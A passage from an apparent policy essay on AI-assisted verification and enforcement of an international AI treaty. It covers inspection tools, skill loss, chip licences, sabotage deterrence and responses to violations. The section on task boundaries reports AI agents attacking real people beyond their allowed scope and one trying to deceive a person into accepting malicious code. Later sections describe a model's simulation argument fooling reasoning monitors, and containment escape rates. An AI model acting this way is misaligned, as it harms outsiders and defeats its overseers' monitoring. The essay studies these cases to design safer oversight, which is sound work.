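The agency could avoid this for paperwork by running a publicly downloadable model on its own computers. The IAEA already has a chatbot that works offline. Suppose the agency receives 5,000 declarations a year, each 50,000 tokens long, and reads them with a model of 100 billion parameters. By the rule of thumb for inference, it needs

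2 × 10¹¹ × 5,000 × 50,000 = 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP,

or about 35 hours on one chip. Even if the real work took ten times as long, one chip would finish in about two weeks.

It is harder to make evaluations independent of the companies, because only the developer can give access to an unreleased model, and many of the best evaluators will have worked for a developer. Governments could legally require developers to give access. Belfield suggests that they let a company accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if it accepts oversight. That would give the agency leverage over a company that needs more chips, but less over one that already has enough.

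The IAEA also depends on the states it inspects. Its regular budget covers inspections, but new capabilities rely heavily on extra money and equipment from member states, according to the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*. It manages part of this risk by sending samples of nuclear material both to its own laboratory and to a network that includes American, Chinese and Russian laboratories. Regular comparison exercises show whether their results agree. An AI agency could do the same with declarations by pairing an American model with a Chinese one, as with the sealed inspectors. This would catch fewer mistakes if both models had learned from much the same text.

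### Errors at scale and lost skills

Australia's Robodebt program shows how far one mistake can spread. Between 2015 and 2019, the government program estimated welfare recipients' earnings by dividing their yearly income by 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in half a year and nothing in the other half appeared to earn A$1,000 every fortnight, and therefore to have wrongly claimed benefits while out of work. The program raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. It used simple arithmetic, not AI, but the government had removed most of the human checks that would have caught the error.

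A treaty agency could make a similar mistake in translation. Under MIRI's draft, the limit for training a new model is 10²⁴ FLOP, but the limit for further training of an old one is 10²³. If the agency's software translated a Chinese term for "further training" simply as "training", a forbidden job of 5 × 10²³ FLOP would look legal in every declaration that used the term. Human translators make mistakes too, but they are less likely to all make the same mistake. The agency could have people retranslate a random sample of declarations and introduce new software a few sites at a time, as the IAEA has done with its image recognition. It could also require a person to confirm every accusation. Confirming accusations wouldn't catch violations the software had missed, so the sample would have to include declarations that the software had cleared.

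These safeguards need staff who can still do the work without AI. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish clinics found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced an AI aid. After the doctors had got used to the aid, they found growths in 22% of the colonoscopies they did without it. Other changes at the clinics might explain part of the drop.

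Treaty inspectors could lose their skills faster, because they would rarely see a real violation. If only one job in 10,000 involved a violation, most inspectors might never see one. The agency could plant fake violations among the real jobs, as airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. With 20 fakes a month, it would have 240 results after a year, enough to measure a true detection rate of 95% to within about three percentage points. If it ran some of these tests with the AI switched off, it would also learn whether its inspectors could still detect violations without it.

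## Do these tasks need dangerous general capabilities?

An agency could test whether its AI inspector works by planting fake violations, but the skill that makes an inspector useful may also make it dangerous. Critics of the cooperative route can argue that if weak AI can do the governance tasks, the tasks may be too modest to stop anyone from building a dangerous system. They can also argue that tasks needing strong AI require somebody to build that AI first, which creates the danger the agreement is supposed to prevent.

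Let N be the minimum ability a task requires, and let D be the ability at which an uncontained model with the wrong goals or a malicious owner could do catastrophic harm. When N is below D, a model just good enough for the task is passively safe. The dilemma defeats the cooperative route only if N is above D for a task the agreement needs, nobody can reliably contain the model, and the model wouldn't otherwise exist. N and D also vary by skill, since a model can be excellent at reading code and poor at reading people.

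| Task | Skill it needs | Harmful use of that skill | Do models of late 2026 have it? | Can restricted access contain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips in pictures | recognising objects | surveillance | yes, including small ones | yes |
| Matching sales, customs and power records | spotting inconsistencies | tracking people, choosing targets | yes, though good forgeries are harder | mostly, if the agency controls who may ask what |
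| Auditing hostile code | working out what a program really does | finding and exploiting security flaws | they have the attack skill; their reliability as auditors is unproven | only if the isolation holds |
| Mediating between governments | inferring what people want and will accept | manipulation | they can persuade; rivals may still mislead them | partly, since the job requires influencing people |
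| Strategic forecasting | knowing how states and companies plan | planning a conflict or a way to cheat | near expert level for events months ahead, unproven for rare ones | partly, since a forecast helps whoever receives it |

### Tasks that weak AI can do

Comparing serial numbers doesn't require AI, and a program that counts chips in camera images may have fewer than 100 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as a 100-billion-parameter language model. The counting program can't write a computer virus or talk a guard into opening a door, with or without a network connection.

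People could already do these jobs, as Yudkowsky might reply. But governments would enforce a treaty, so the AI only has to save labour. Where a treaty lacks intelligent inspectors, it can also rely on intrusive rules. MIRI's draft, for example, requires operators to switch off chips whose work the monitors can't identify. Strong AI is therefore most useful for a more permissive agreement, in which companies keep running chips while inspectors check what they compute.

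### Auditing code and breaking into networks

An inspector that audits hostile code looks for behaviour its programmers tried to hide. Someone trying to break into a computer also looks for behaviour that the program's description leaves out, so the two skills overlap heavily.

The best recent evidence of that skill comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests how well models can attack simulated networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a much harder test. Zero Energy is a simulated research company with stronger defences, and its designers left no deliberate way in. The two OpenAI models in the title took control in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

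Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models received only an objective. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools to crack a network that AISI had spent five months designing and building. A code auditor would have to work in much the same way. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

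The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a fault in a router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI thinks the models can probably do more than it measured, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

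For code auditing, N therefore seems close to D or above it. OpenAI places Astra at "Critical", the top level of its scale for cyber risk, and says its safeguards have to cover both malicious users and unauthorised action by the model. Those safeguards could also obstruct an inspectorate, because a filter that blocks searches for security flaws may block a legitimate audit. The inspectorate might then need the unfiltered version, which needs the most containment.

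Developers can sometimes remove a dangerous skill instead. In October 2026, AISI reported on openly downloadable protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous knowledge out of the training data. It found the filtering effective and selective, though further training may undo it. That weakness matters less for a model on a sealed machine, where nobody can retrain it. Filtering is less suited to code auditing, because a model that knows nothing about security flaws would probably audit code poorly, while dangerous proteins are a fairly separate subject.

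### Mediation and persuasion

A mediator has to work out what each government wants and propose terms they will all accept. The same understanding would help an AI manipulate the negotiators.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. The team, mainly from Oxford and AISI, first published its results in June. In the main test, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group who chatted about something unrelated to politics.

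AI raised agreement by about 13 points. Members of the public raised it by 4.7 points, the best performers from an earlier persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters by 8.3. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. Some of them then practised against the AI that had beaten them, which brought their effect to 9.7 points.

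In another experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who had talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were bad at spotting false claims.

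Restricting a mediator's messages would therefore remove much of its advantage in persuasion. It needn't make the mediator much worse at its job, because the mediator can compare 17 million packages of terms internally and then send a short draft. But even with short, slow messages, the AI was as persuasive as a coached champion debater. Governments could restrict the mediator further by having it send only numbers and treaty text, but they would lose its explanations.

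Hackenburg and colleagues studied paid volunteers who had little at stake, and trained diplomats with instructions from home may be harder to persuade. Among participants the team contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. But the effect may not have time to fade if a negotiator talks to the same mediator every week, and even a short-lived effect could matter if it lasts until a treaty is signed.

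### Forecasting and planning

A strategic forecaster has to know how governments conceal projects, respond to threats and exploit a lead. A government that wants to cheat could describe a hundred ways to hide a cluster, ask how likely each is to succeed, and choose the best. This could happen even if the AI worked correctly, and sealing the machine wouldn't prevent it, because the forecasts themselves are the harmful information.

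Controlling which questions the shared forecaster answers would help more than controlling the forecaster itself. If both governments had to approve each question and both saw the answer, neither could use the forecaster to test secret plans. Either could still build a private forecaster to do so, since the underlying models are commercially available. The shared forecaster therefore adds little danger, and refusing to build it wouldn't stop governments from testing secret plans.

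### When the boundary is only an instruction

Several incidents in 2026 tested whether AI agents stay within a task. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and China's Moonshot AI were among the companies that disclosed unwanted behaviour by their agents that year, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

AISI's *Incident Report* gives the clearest account of such a case. In July, AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. It had switched off the safeguards and allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. In 10 runs, an agent used that access to act against real people or organisations. In the worst of these, it tried to deceive someone into accepting malicious code. That person refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted this way against real targets in nine of its 43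 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35.

The agents were still pursuing the bounded goal of finishing the exercise. Anthropic also found no sign that its models had any goal beyond the assigned exercises in four earlier incidents, in which a wrong setting had given them internet access during tests. In some cases, the models tried to stop the task. A fixed goal with a defined end didn't limit the means used to reach it. The repaired cauldron rule has the same flaw, since it permits flooding the building as long as the cauldron ends up full.

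The instructions were partly to blame. OpenAI points out that AISI's prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several that were off limits. But nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders on the internet alone, and some prompts contained an error that made the exercise look impossible to complete within the rules.

Clearer instructions might not have been enough. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for AISI. Mythos 5 often went ahead with an attack even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. They found similar results in other companies' models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack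 in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

These were attack exercises with the safeguards off, so the rates don't apply to an AI that reads power logs. The closest governance task is again the code audit. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks make agents more likely to break rules, and a host who withholds a file could make an audit impossible. An inspector that can report "unclear" always has a permitted way to finish, so designers should make sure its training doesn't penalise this answer.

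AISI also concluded that containment should not depend on a model complying with its limits. It resumed most of its testing that autumn with tighter internet controls and live monitoring, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. An inspectorate could go further and use computers with no network hardware, which can't be left connected by mistake.

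Isolation can fail too, and the pattern of failures matters. Suppose an agency runs 10,000 inspections a month, the model oversteps its task in one of every 1,000, and the isolation independently fails in one of every 1,000. The agency should then expect

10,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.01

escapes a month, or about one every eight years. But a wrong setting usually affects every job until somebody notices it. If the isolation failed for all jobs in one month out of 1,000, the long-run average would be the same, but that month would bring about ten escapes. The agency should therefore test the isolation separately and often, without waiting for a model to find the fault.

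### Can a safer kind of AI do the work?

Yudkowsky's view that an AI strong enough to be useful is never passively safe applies well to the code auditor, since a model able to do that job is safe only while somebody keeps it contained. It applies poorly to the chip counter. Yudkowsky never meant it to cover such jobs, because he was asking what could stop every other AI project without help from those projects' governments.

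Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that strong AI needn't be a single agent with lasting goals. He described AI as a growing collection of services, including the service of developing new ones. Each service gets a task and limited time and computing, delivers a result and stops. His case rests partly on the distinction between broad knowledge and broad goals. A translation program may need wide knowledge of the world, but this gives it no reason to do anything beyond translating.

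The most common objection is commercial. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argued that companies will build AIs that act by themselves, because these save their owners more work than AIs that wait for instructions. As he predicted, companies in 2026 sell their models as general agents that work alone for hours. But a government can run the same model as a service, with one set of files, no memory of earlier jobs and a single report at the end. This applies Drexler's limits on time and access while leaving the model general. A purpose-built system would be safer where one works, as with the chip counter.

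In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose designing AI differently, as a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. One part would produce theories to explain the data, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories, with an honest measure of uncertainty. An inspector could ask it, "How likely is it that this program trains a model above the limit?" It could also estimate the risk of harm from actions that other AI systems propose, and block an action if the risk is too high.

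A Scientist AI would suit verification and forecasting because both require only judgements, not actions. It would be less useful for mediation, where somebody has to decide what to propose. Its owner could also misuse it by repeatedly asking which step is most likely to achieve some aim and then carrying out each step, which would make the predictor part of an agent. The 2025 paper only proposes a design, so waiting for a proven version might delay a treaty for years.

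A simpler answer to the dilemma is that existing models are good enough. If GPT-6.2 Astra can already work out how an unfamiliar network behaves, governments don't have to train anything stronger to audit code. Forethought notes that task-specific data and better surrounding software can greatly improve an existing model's performance on a given task. Governments could therefore agree to stop further training and use the models they already have. For an agreement made now, this is a better answer than Drexler's or Bengio's because it requires no new kind of AI. It wouldn't have helped in 2022, when no existing model could have done the harder tasks.

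Existing models haven't been proven reliable, but testing their reliability takes no dangerous research. However, their abilities can still grow after training stops. AISI found that its agents could solve harder problems when given more computing power, so the software and computing that make an old model a better inspector could also make it a better attacker. This answer also means accepting that models at or near D already exist, and that companies must protect them from theft for as long as the agreement lasts.

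### Can monitors keep up with cheats?

A treaty that stops AI progress also stops the inspectors' AI from improving. A state that secretly trains a better model could use it to disguise the rest of the project, forge records and break into the monitoring system. If detection depends on having the better AI, complying with the treaty puts the honest side at a disadvantage.

However, the cheat doesn't start with the better model, so it has to hide its first violation using the same AI as everyone else. Suppose a secret project takes ten months and monitors have a 20% chance of finding it each month. They then have a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% chance of finding it before it finishes. If a new model makes the project undetectable after the fifth month, they still have a 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% chance. Most of the chance of detection comes in the early months, so monitors should concentrate on new building sites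 and missing chips. This calculation doesn't apply to a state that already had a better model when the treaty began and kept it secret.

Cheats outside the leading companies would probably have weaker AI at first, but only for a short time. In mid-2026, AISI estimated that the best openly downloadable models were four to seven months behind leading closed models in cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so if the estimate still holds, a downloadable model with similar cyber skills could appear between January and April 2027.

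Advocates of physical checks reply that monitors don't have to outthink anyone. The run of 10²⁶ FLOP described earlier draws 29 megawatts for 100 days, or about 70 gigawatt-hours of electricity. However intelligent the chip owner's AI is, it can't make the same chips do the same arithmetic without that power, or compute anything on chips that inspectors have unplugged and sealed.

Someone who wants to cheat can still attack the instruments. Critch's critics thought that software that can recognise a rogue AI could probably be hacked, especially if it needs regular updates. But another commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* described devices that are much harder to attack, with fixed programs, very few inputs and several separate computers that check one another's results. One of the critics agreed that a machine that plays noughts and crosses perfectly could be impossible to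 hack without physical tampering.

Both points can be true, and together they suggest favoring rules that are simple to check. A simple device can check that a rack draws no power, but not that a busy rack is doing only permitted work. The more a treaty relies on rules that a simple device can check, the less a cheater gains from better AI.

AI monitors that judge behaviour can be fooled more easily. Anthropic's tests on the three main incidents found that monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's argument that it was in a simulation also convinced them. Separate monitors that block harmful actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably. An AI inspector should therefore give more weight to what a cluster did than to any explanation that came with its files.

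Physical checks are weakest at undeclared sites, because somebody has to think of looking there. A better AI could help a cheating party choose the building, spread out the purchases and invent a business to explain the electricity use. It could also do much of the work itself, so fewer people would know about the site and be able to report it.

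## What happens after a violation is detected?

Finding a hidden cluster doesn't shut it down. The American strategist Fred Iklé made this point about a proposed nuclear test ban in *After Detection – What?* (1961), when most of the debate was about how to catch cheats. He argued that detection deters only if a response follows, and that a government will still cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

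Iklé sorted the possible reactions to a violation in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960). World opinion may turn against the violator. The injured country may change its policy towards the violator, rebuild the military position it would have had without the agreement, or go further and punish the violator. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He also doubted that rebuilding would deter anyone, because a violator would gain if it escaped notice and be no worse off if caught than if there had been no agreement.

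Suppose that cheating would gain a state G. The others detect it with probability d and, once they have detected it, respond with probability r. A response takes away the gain and adds a penalty L. On average, cheating is then worth

(1 − dr)G − drL.

If the response only restores the old position, the penalty L is zero, and cheating has a positive expected gain unless detection and response are both certain. If the chance of detection, d, is 90% but the chance of a response, r, is only 20%, the penalty has to be more than 4.6 times the gain for cheating to lose on average. Perfect detection would lower the required penalty only to 4 times the gain. Keeping d at 90% and raising r to 80% would lower it to 0.4 times.

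### Evidence, will and means

In *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, the defence analyst Brad Roberts (2001) found few cases in which anyone had brought a cheating state back into compliance, except where its government had changed, as in Russia. His examples include responses that failed for lack of sufficient evidence, will or means.

Evidence of a violation is of little use if other governments don't believe it. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. It couldn't convince its own allies, and many concluded that they couldn't trust American evidence. Roberts adds that governments often find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to act on it, so when evidence seems inadequate, the real problem may be that they don't want to act. If an AI inspector gave only a one-word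 verdict, governments could easily argue about it instead of acting.

States are most likely to lack the will to respond when a violation doesn't threaten them. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern countries showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian countries little interest in Iraq's. A training run that might kill everyone should concern every state, but it will concern only governments that believe in the danger.

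Governments may also be convinced of a violation and willing to act, but have no useful response. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 and wasn't going to rebuild them just because Russia had kept some. Iklé's restorative measures have the same problem for AI. If one state starts a forbidden training run and its rival answers with another, this may restore the military balance, but it leaves the world with two dangerous projects.

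### How much time is there?

Even a good response fails if it comes too late. Breakout time runs from the start of a violation to a result that nobody can undo, so the governments need

detection time + decision time + response time < breakout time.

Take a limit just below 10²⁶ FLOP. At the chip speed used earlier, a forbidden run of that size takes about 290 days on 10,000 chips and 29 days on 100,000. The MIRI draft treaty sets deadlines for some of the steps that follow a suspicion. A government has to acknowledge an accusation within 36 hours and explain itself within 5 days. The model for this clause was the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows 10 days, and Scher and colleagues think that even 5 may be too many. With assumed times for the other steps, a fast response looks like this:

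| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| The accused government explains itself (draft's deadline) | 5 |
| The treaty's executive council agrees to an inspection (assumed) | 3 |
| The government opens the site (draft's deadline) | 1 |
| Inspectors work out what the chips are doing (assumed) | 4 |
| The council chooses a response (assumed) | 7 |
| Somebody stops the chips (assumed) | 3 |
| **Total** | **23** |

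That leaves 267 days to notice the run on 10,000 chips, but only 6 days to notice the run on 100,000.

Building the larger cluster in secret would also take months, which gives the monitors extra time, but a state that already has 100,000 chips in a declared data centre can expel the inspectors and start training the same day. Other governments would know about the violation immediately but have only 29 days to respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for finding covert violations don't prevent open ones. They considered destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, which might stretch breakout time to a decade or more. They decided against it because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because they think monitoring and a real willingness to enforce the treaty would be enough.

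Nuclear inspectors have worked with this problem for decades. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material needed for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. It then estimates how long a state would need to turn that material into weapon parts and sets a goal for how soon inspectors should detect that it is missing. The goal is one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent reactor fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. But the IAEA estimates that plutonium metal could be made into weapon parts in 7 to 10 days. A state that took the metal the day after an inspection could therefore finish the parts well before the next one, so even the most experienced inspectorate doesn't always satisfy the timing condition.

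Progress towards a bomb is also easier to undo than progress towards an AI model. A state that hands over 8 kilograms of plutonium no longer has it, and inspectors can weigh what they receive. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. A fast network connection of 10 gigabits per second can copy it in under three minutes. A government that surrenders the file can't prove that it kept no copy. Other states can still take away the chips needed to run the model, but running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. Daley therefore writes that a system that detects a run after the model has been trained and copied provides "information, not a warning".

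Stopping a run halfway has a similar problem, because engineers save intermediate versions of a model in case a machine fails. If the 100,000-chip run stops on day 20, its owner can restart from the saved version and finish in another 9 days. A suspension that leaves the chips and the saved version in place therefore makes the next breakout shorter. An effective response has to remove the chips or keep them off under supervision for as long as the agreement lasts.

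### What happened to earlier cheats

In 1992 inspectors found signs that North Korea had made more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused a special inspection and threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1994 it agreed to freeze plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. Roberts writes that Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, thought sanctions had helped bring about the agreement. The freeze lasted eight years. North Korea left the treaty in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 and kept its programme despite the UN sanctions that followed.

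Iraq was treated much more harshly after it lost the Gulf War in 1991. UN inspectors stayed for more than seven years and destroyed large amounts of weapons and equipment while Iraq obstructed them. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. In 2001 Roberts counted Iraq as an unsolved case that threatened the credibility of arms control. But after the 2003 invasion, American investigators found only old remnants of chemical weapons and concluded that Iraq had given up its stockpile in 1991. The response had largely worked, but the governments responsible for it couldn't tell, and two of them went to war partly over weapons that no longer existed.

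An exile group revealed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, but the UN Security Council didn't impose sanctions until December 2006. The United States and Israel reportedly used a computer worm called Stuxnet, which destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010, but Iran continued to enrich uranium. A 2015 deal lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. The United States left the deal in 2018, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying with it, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits a year later. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and by early 2026 another war had stopped inspections altogether.

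The fastest success was in Syria. On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Syria hadn't joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it had accepted an older ban on using such weapons. The United States threatened air strikes. Within 24 days of the attack, the United States and Russia, Syria's protector, had agreed on a plan to remove the weapons. Syria joined the convention, and by June 2014 ships had carried away the last of its 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. But Syria hadn't declared everything, and investigators blamed its government for another sarin attack in 2017.

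Russia itself faced much weaker pressure. In 2014, the United States publicly accused it of testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Russia denied this and later deployed the missile. In 2019, the United States left the treaty and began work on similar missiles. Iklé had thought this kind of restorative response too weak to deter anyone.

The two most effective responses were in Iraq and Syria. In both cases, the violator was much weaker than the states confronting it and had either lost a war or faced a believable threat of attack. No great power blocked the response at the decisive moment, and the violator had something physical to give up that outsiders could count and destroy. North Korea's freeze and Iran's 2015 deal show that a mix of pressure and reward can work without a threat of invasion, but both lasted only as long as each government wanted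 them to.

A violation by the United States or China would resemble the INF case more than the Syrian one. Past responses were also slow compared with the 29-day training run. Even the Syrian agreement, which took 24 days to reach, would have come only 5 days before the run ended, and removing the chemicals took another nine months. The four years between the discovery at Natanz and the first sanctions were long enough for about 50 such runs in a row.

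### Inspections, sanctions and chip supply

Most proposals for AI begin with mild measures. Daley suggests that the parties inspect each other more closely and suspend access to each other's markets, after agreeing beforehand on what counts as a serious breach. Under the MIRI draft, the council can demand more monitoring, make a state give up hardware, or call for sanctions. Closer inspection is useful when a violation may be an honest mistake, and it does little harm if the accused turns out to be innocent.

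In the main version of the draft, however, the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself, as well as an inspection. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a council of 15 countries that decides most matters by majority. No country could veto an inspection under that treaty, but the United States and China, which own most of the chips, may refuse to let the other thirteen outvote them.

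Cutting off the supply of new chips wouldn't stop a run already under way. If a tenth of a cluster's chips broke down every year, it would lose less than 1% of them in 29 days. The threat of a cutoff matters more to a country that plans to keep expanding its computing capacity, and it will matter less to China as its own chip industry grows. Sanctions also take time to have an effect. Iklé expected them to have more effect on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and a government that thinks superintelligence will make it dominant may be willing to accept a few bad years for its exporters.

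The MIRI draft tries to deal with this by deterring withdrawal. A state may leave after 12 months' notice, but it must first hand over or permanently disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues found no earlier treaty with terms this strict. They concede that withdrawal is hard to deter, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the sanctions. They also suggest putting important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate the chips if the owner broke the agreement.

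### Chips that need a licence to run

Hardware could respond much faster. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes chips that need regular permission to keep working. Each chip would have a counter in a protected part of its circuits. A licence is a short message that names the chip, allows it a certain amount of work, and carries a signature that only the licensing body can produce. The chip checks the signature and resets its counter. When the counter reaches zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence.

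Hendrycks and colleagues propose this mainly to make smuggled chips useless. Scher and colleagues suggest a version for states in which several governments must sign every licence. If China broke the agreement, the United States would stop signing, and the licences on Chinese chips would expire.

A kill switch is a simpler device that lets one side shut off the other's chips. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four include kill switches and three include licences that work without an internet connection. Someone has to press a kill switch during a crisis, whereas a licence expires unless someone signs a new one. Licences are the only proposed response that lets a government enforce the agreement by doing nothing, even if it hesitates or can't reach a decision.

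The licences have to be short. Suppose that each lasts 7 days and that the renewal dates of 100,000 chips are spread evenly over the week. After a breach, the number of working chips falls steadily to zero as their licences expire. In that time they complete about 350,000 chip-days of work, or 12% of the 2.9 million that a 10²⁶ FLOP run needs. Thirty-day licences renewed just before the breach would let the whole run finish. Even with 7-day licences, the chips complete 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twelve times MIRI's limit. The full cluster could reach that limit in about seven hours, so enforcing it would require licences that cover a fixed amount of computing instead of a number of days.

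A state has physical control of its chips, so its engineers could spend months looking for a way round the counter. As with location checks, owners of older chips might refuse the necessary update, and a country with its own chip factories could make chips without the lock. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend such features alongside export controls and don't claim that they provide perfect security.

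If hospitals, banks and power companies came to depend on licensed chips, a government could also threaten to stop signing licenses in an unrelated dispute, such as one over fishing rights. Each side could shut down much of the other's economy, which may discourage cheating but would also make both sides nervous. The parties could exempt small clusters and chips that run approved models for essential services, as long as inspectors could check that those chips did nothing else.

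### The right to use force

As a last resort, the MIRI draft allows "Protective Actions", which include hacking a project to sabotage it, seizing chips, and attacking AI hardware with military force. Before acting, a state needs credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence or is about to start. It should first try sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, unless there is no time. It must limit harm to civilians and publish what it is attacking, why, and when it will stop. It may not use the action to take territory or change a government.

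The other parties promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression or retaliate against it. The council reviews each action, but the attacking state doesn't need its prior approval. This avoids a veto and saves time, but lets one government act on its own reading of the evidence, as the United States and Britain did in Iraq in 2003. A state that has already broken the training limit may also break its promise not to retaliate after an air strike.

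Scher and colleagues admit that similar treaties usually leave such threats unspoken. They prefer to state the threats openly so that every government knows what to expect and the treaty can limit the use of force.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think that states don't need a treaty to threaten each other's AI projects. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because it expects to be destroyed in return. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they proposed the idea.

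Hendrycks and colleagues, like Katzke and Futerman, expect states to attack a rival's superintelligence project before it finishes. They think the project would threaten other states whether or not the rival kept control of the system. The attackers might begin with spying, then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, they could openly attack the cooling and power systems with computer viruses, and finally bomb the data centre. Since every government can foresee this, none should start such a project. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this situation largely exists already.

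Critics object that a rival may not see the decisive moment coming, because a sudden improvement in algorithms, unlike a nuclear attack, may look like ordinary work from outside. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that AI companies are easy to spy on. They argue that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to get into most of them, and that protecting a company against a superpower's spies could take years. This argument is persuasive for the large companies of 2025, but less so for a secret military project with a few hundred carefully chosen staff.

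Another objection is that secret attacks may not deter a rival. If an attacker makes a training run fail and the owners blame a software fault, they lose some time but don't learn that anyone is willing to stop them. If the attacker reveals itself, the owners can repair the weakness and may retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's *readiness* to attack to be common knowledge, even if some attacks stay secret. That could work, but the rival also has to believe the attacks will succeed. Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme without ending it, and an AI company that keeps backups may lose only a few days of work.

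The most serious worry is escalation. Governments have not agreed how advanced a project must be before sabotage is justified, so one may attack what another considers an ordinary commercial data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that the powers describe the steps of escalation to each other in advance, prepare cyberattacks so that they needn't use missiles, and build large data centres far from cities. A state might instead bury its data centre for protection, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and that rivals could sabotage it in the meantime.

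Hendrycks and colleagues also see sabotage as a reason to accept inspections. A company that only runs chatbots for customers would want to prove that before somebody attacks its power supply. They recommend inspections by AI, which could provide that proof, and shared off-switches could replace some of the sabotage. They don't expect the stand-off to last for decades. On this reading, MAIM could lead to an agreement, and it resembles the MIRI draft more than their criticism of moratoriums suggests, since both plans rely on inspections backed by a threat. But the threat might lead some governments to hide their projects better instead of negotiating.

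### What bounded AI can do about a violation

AI can help most with evidence. Suppose inspectors find 3,000 unregistered chips in a warehouse. An AI could compare their serial numbers with factory and customs records, trace payments through a chain of front companies, and list the people or organisations most likely to own them. It could also detect that six small computing jobs at different companies used parts of the same training program and probably belonged to one forbidden run. Governments would then know whom to confront and whether a state was involved.

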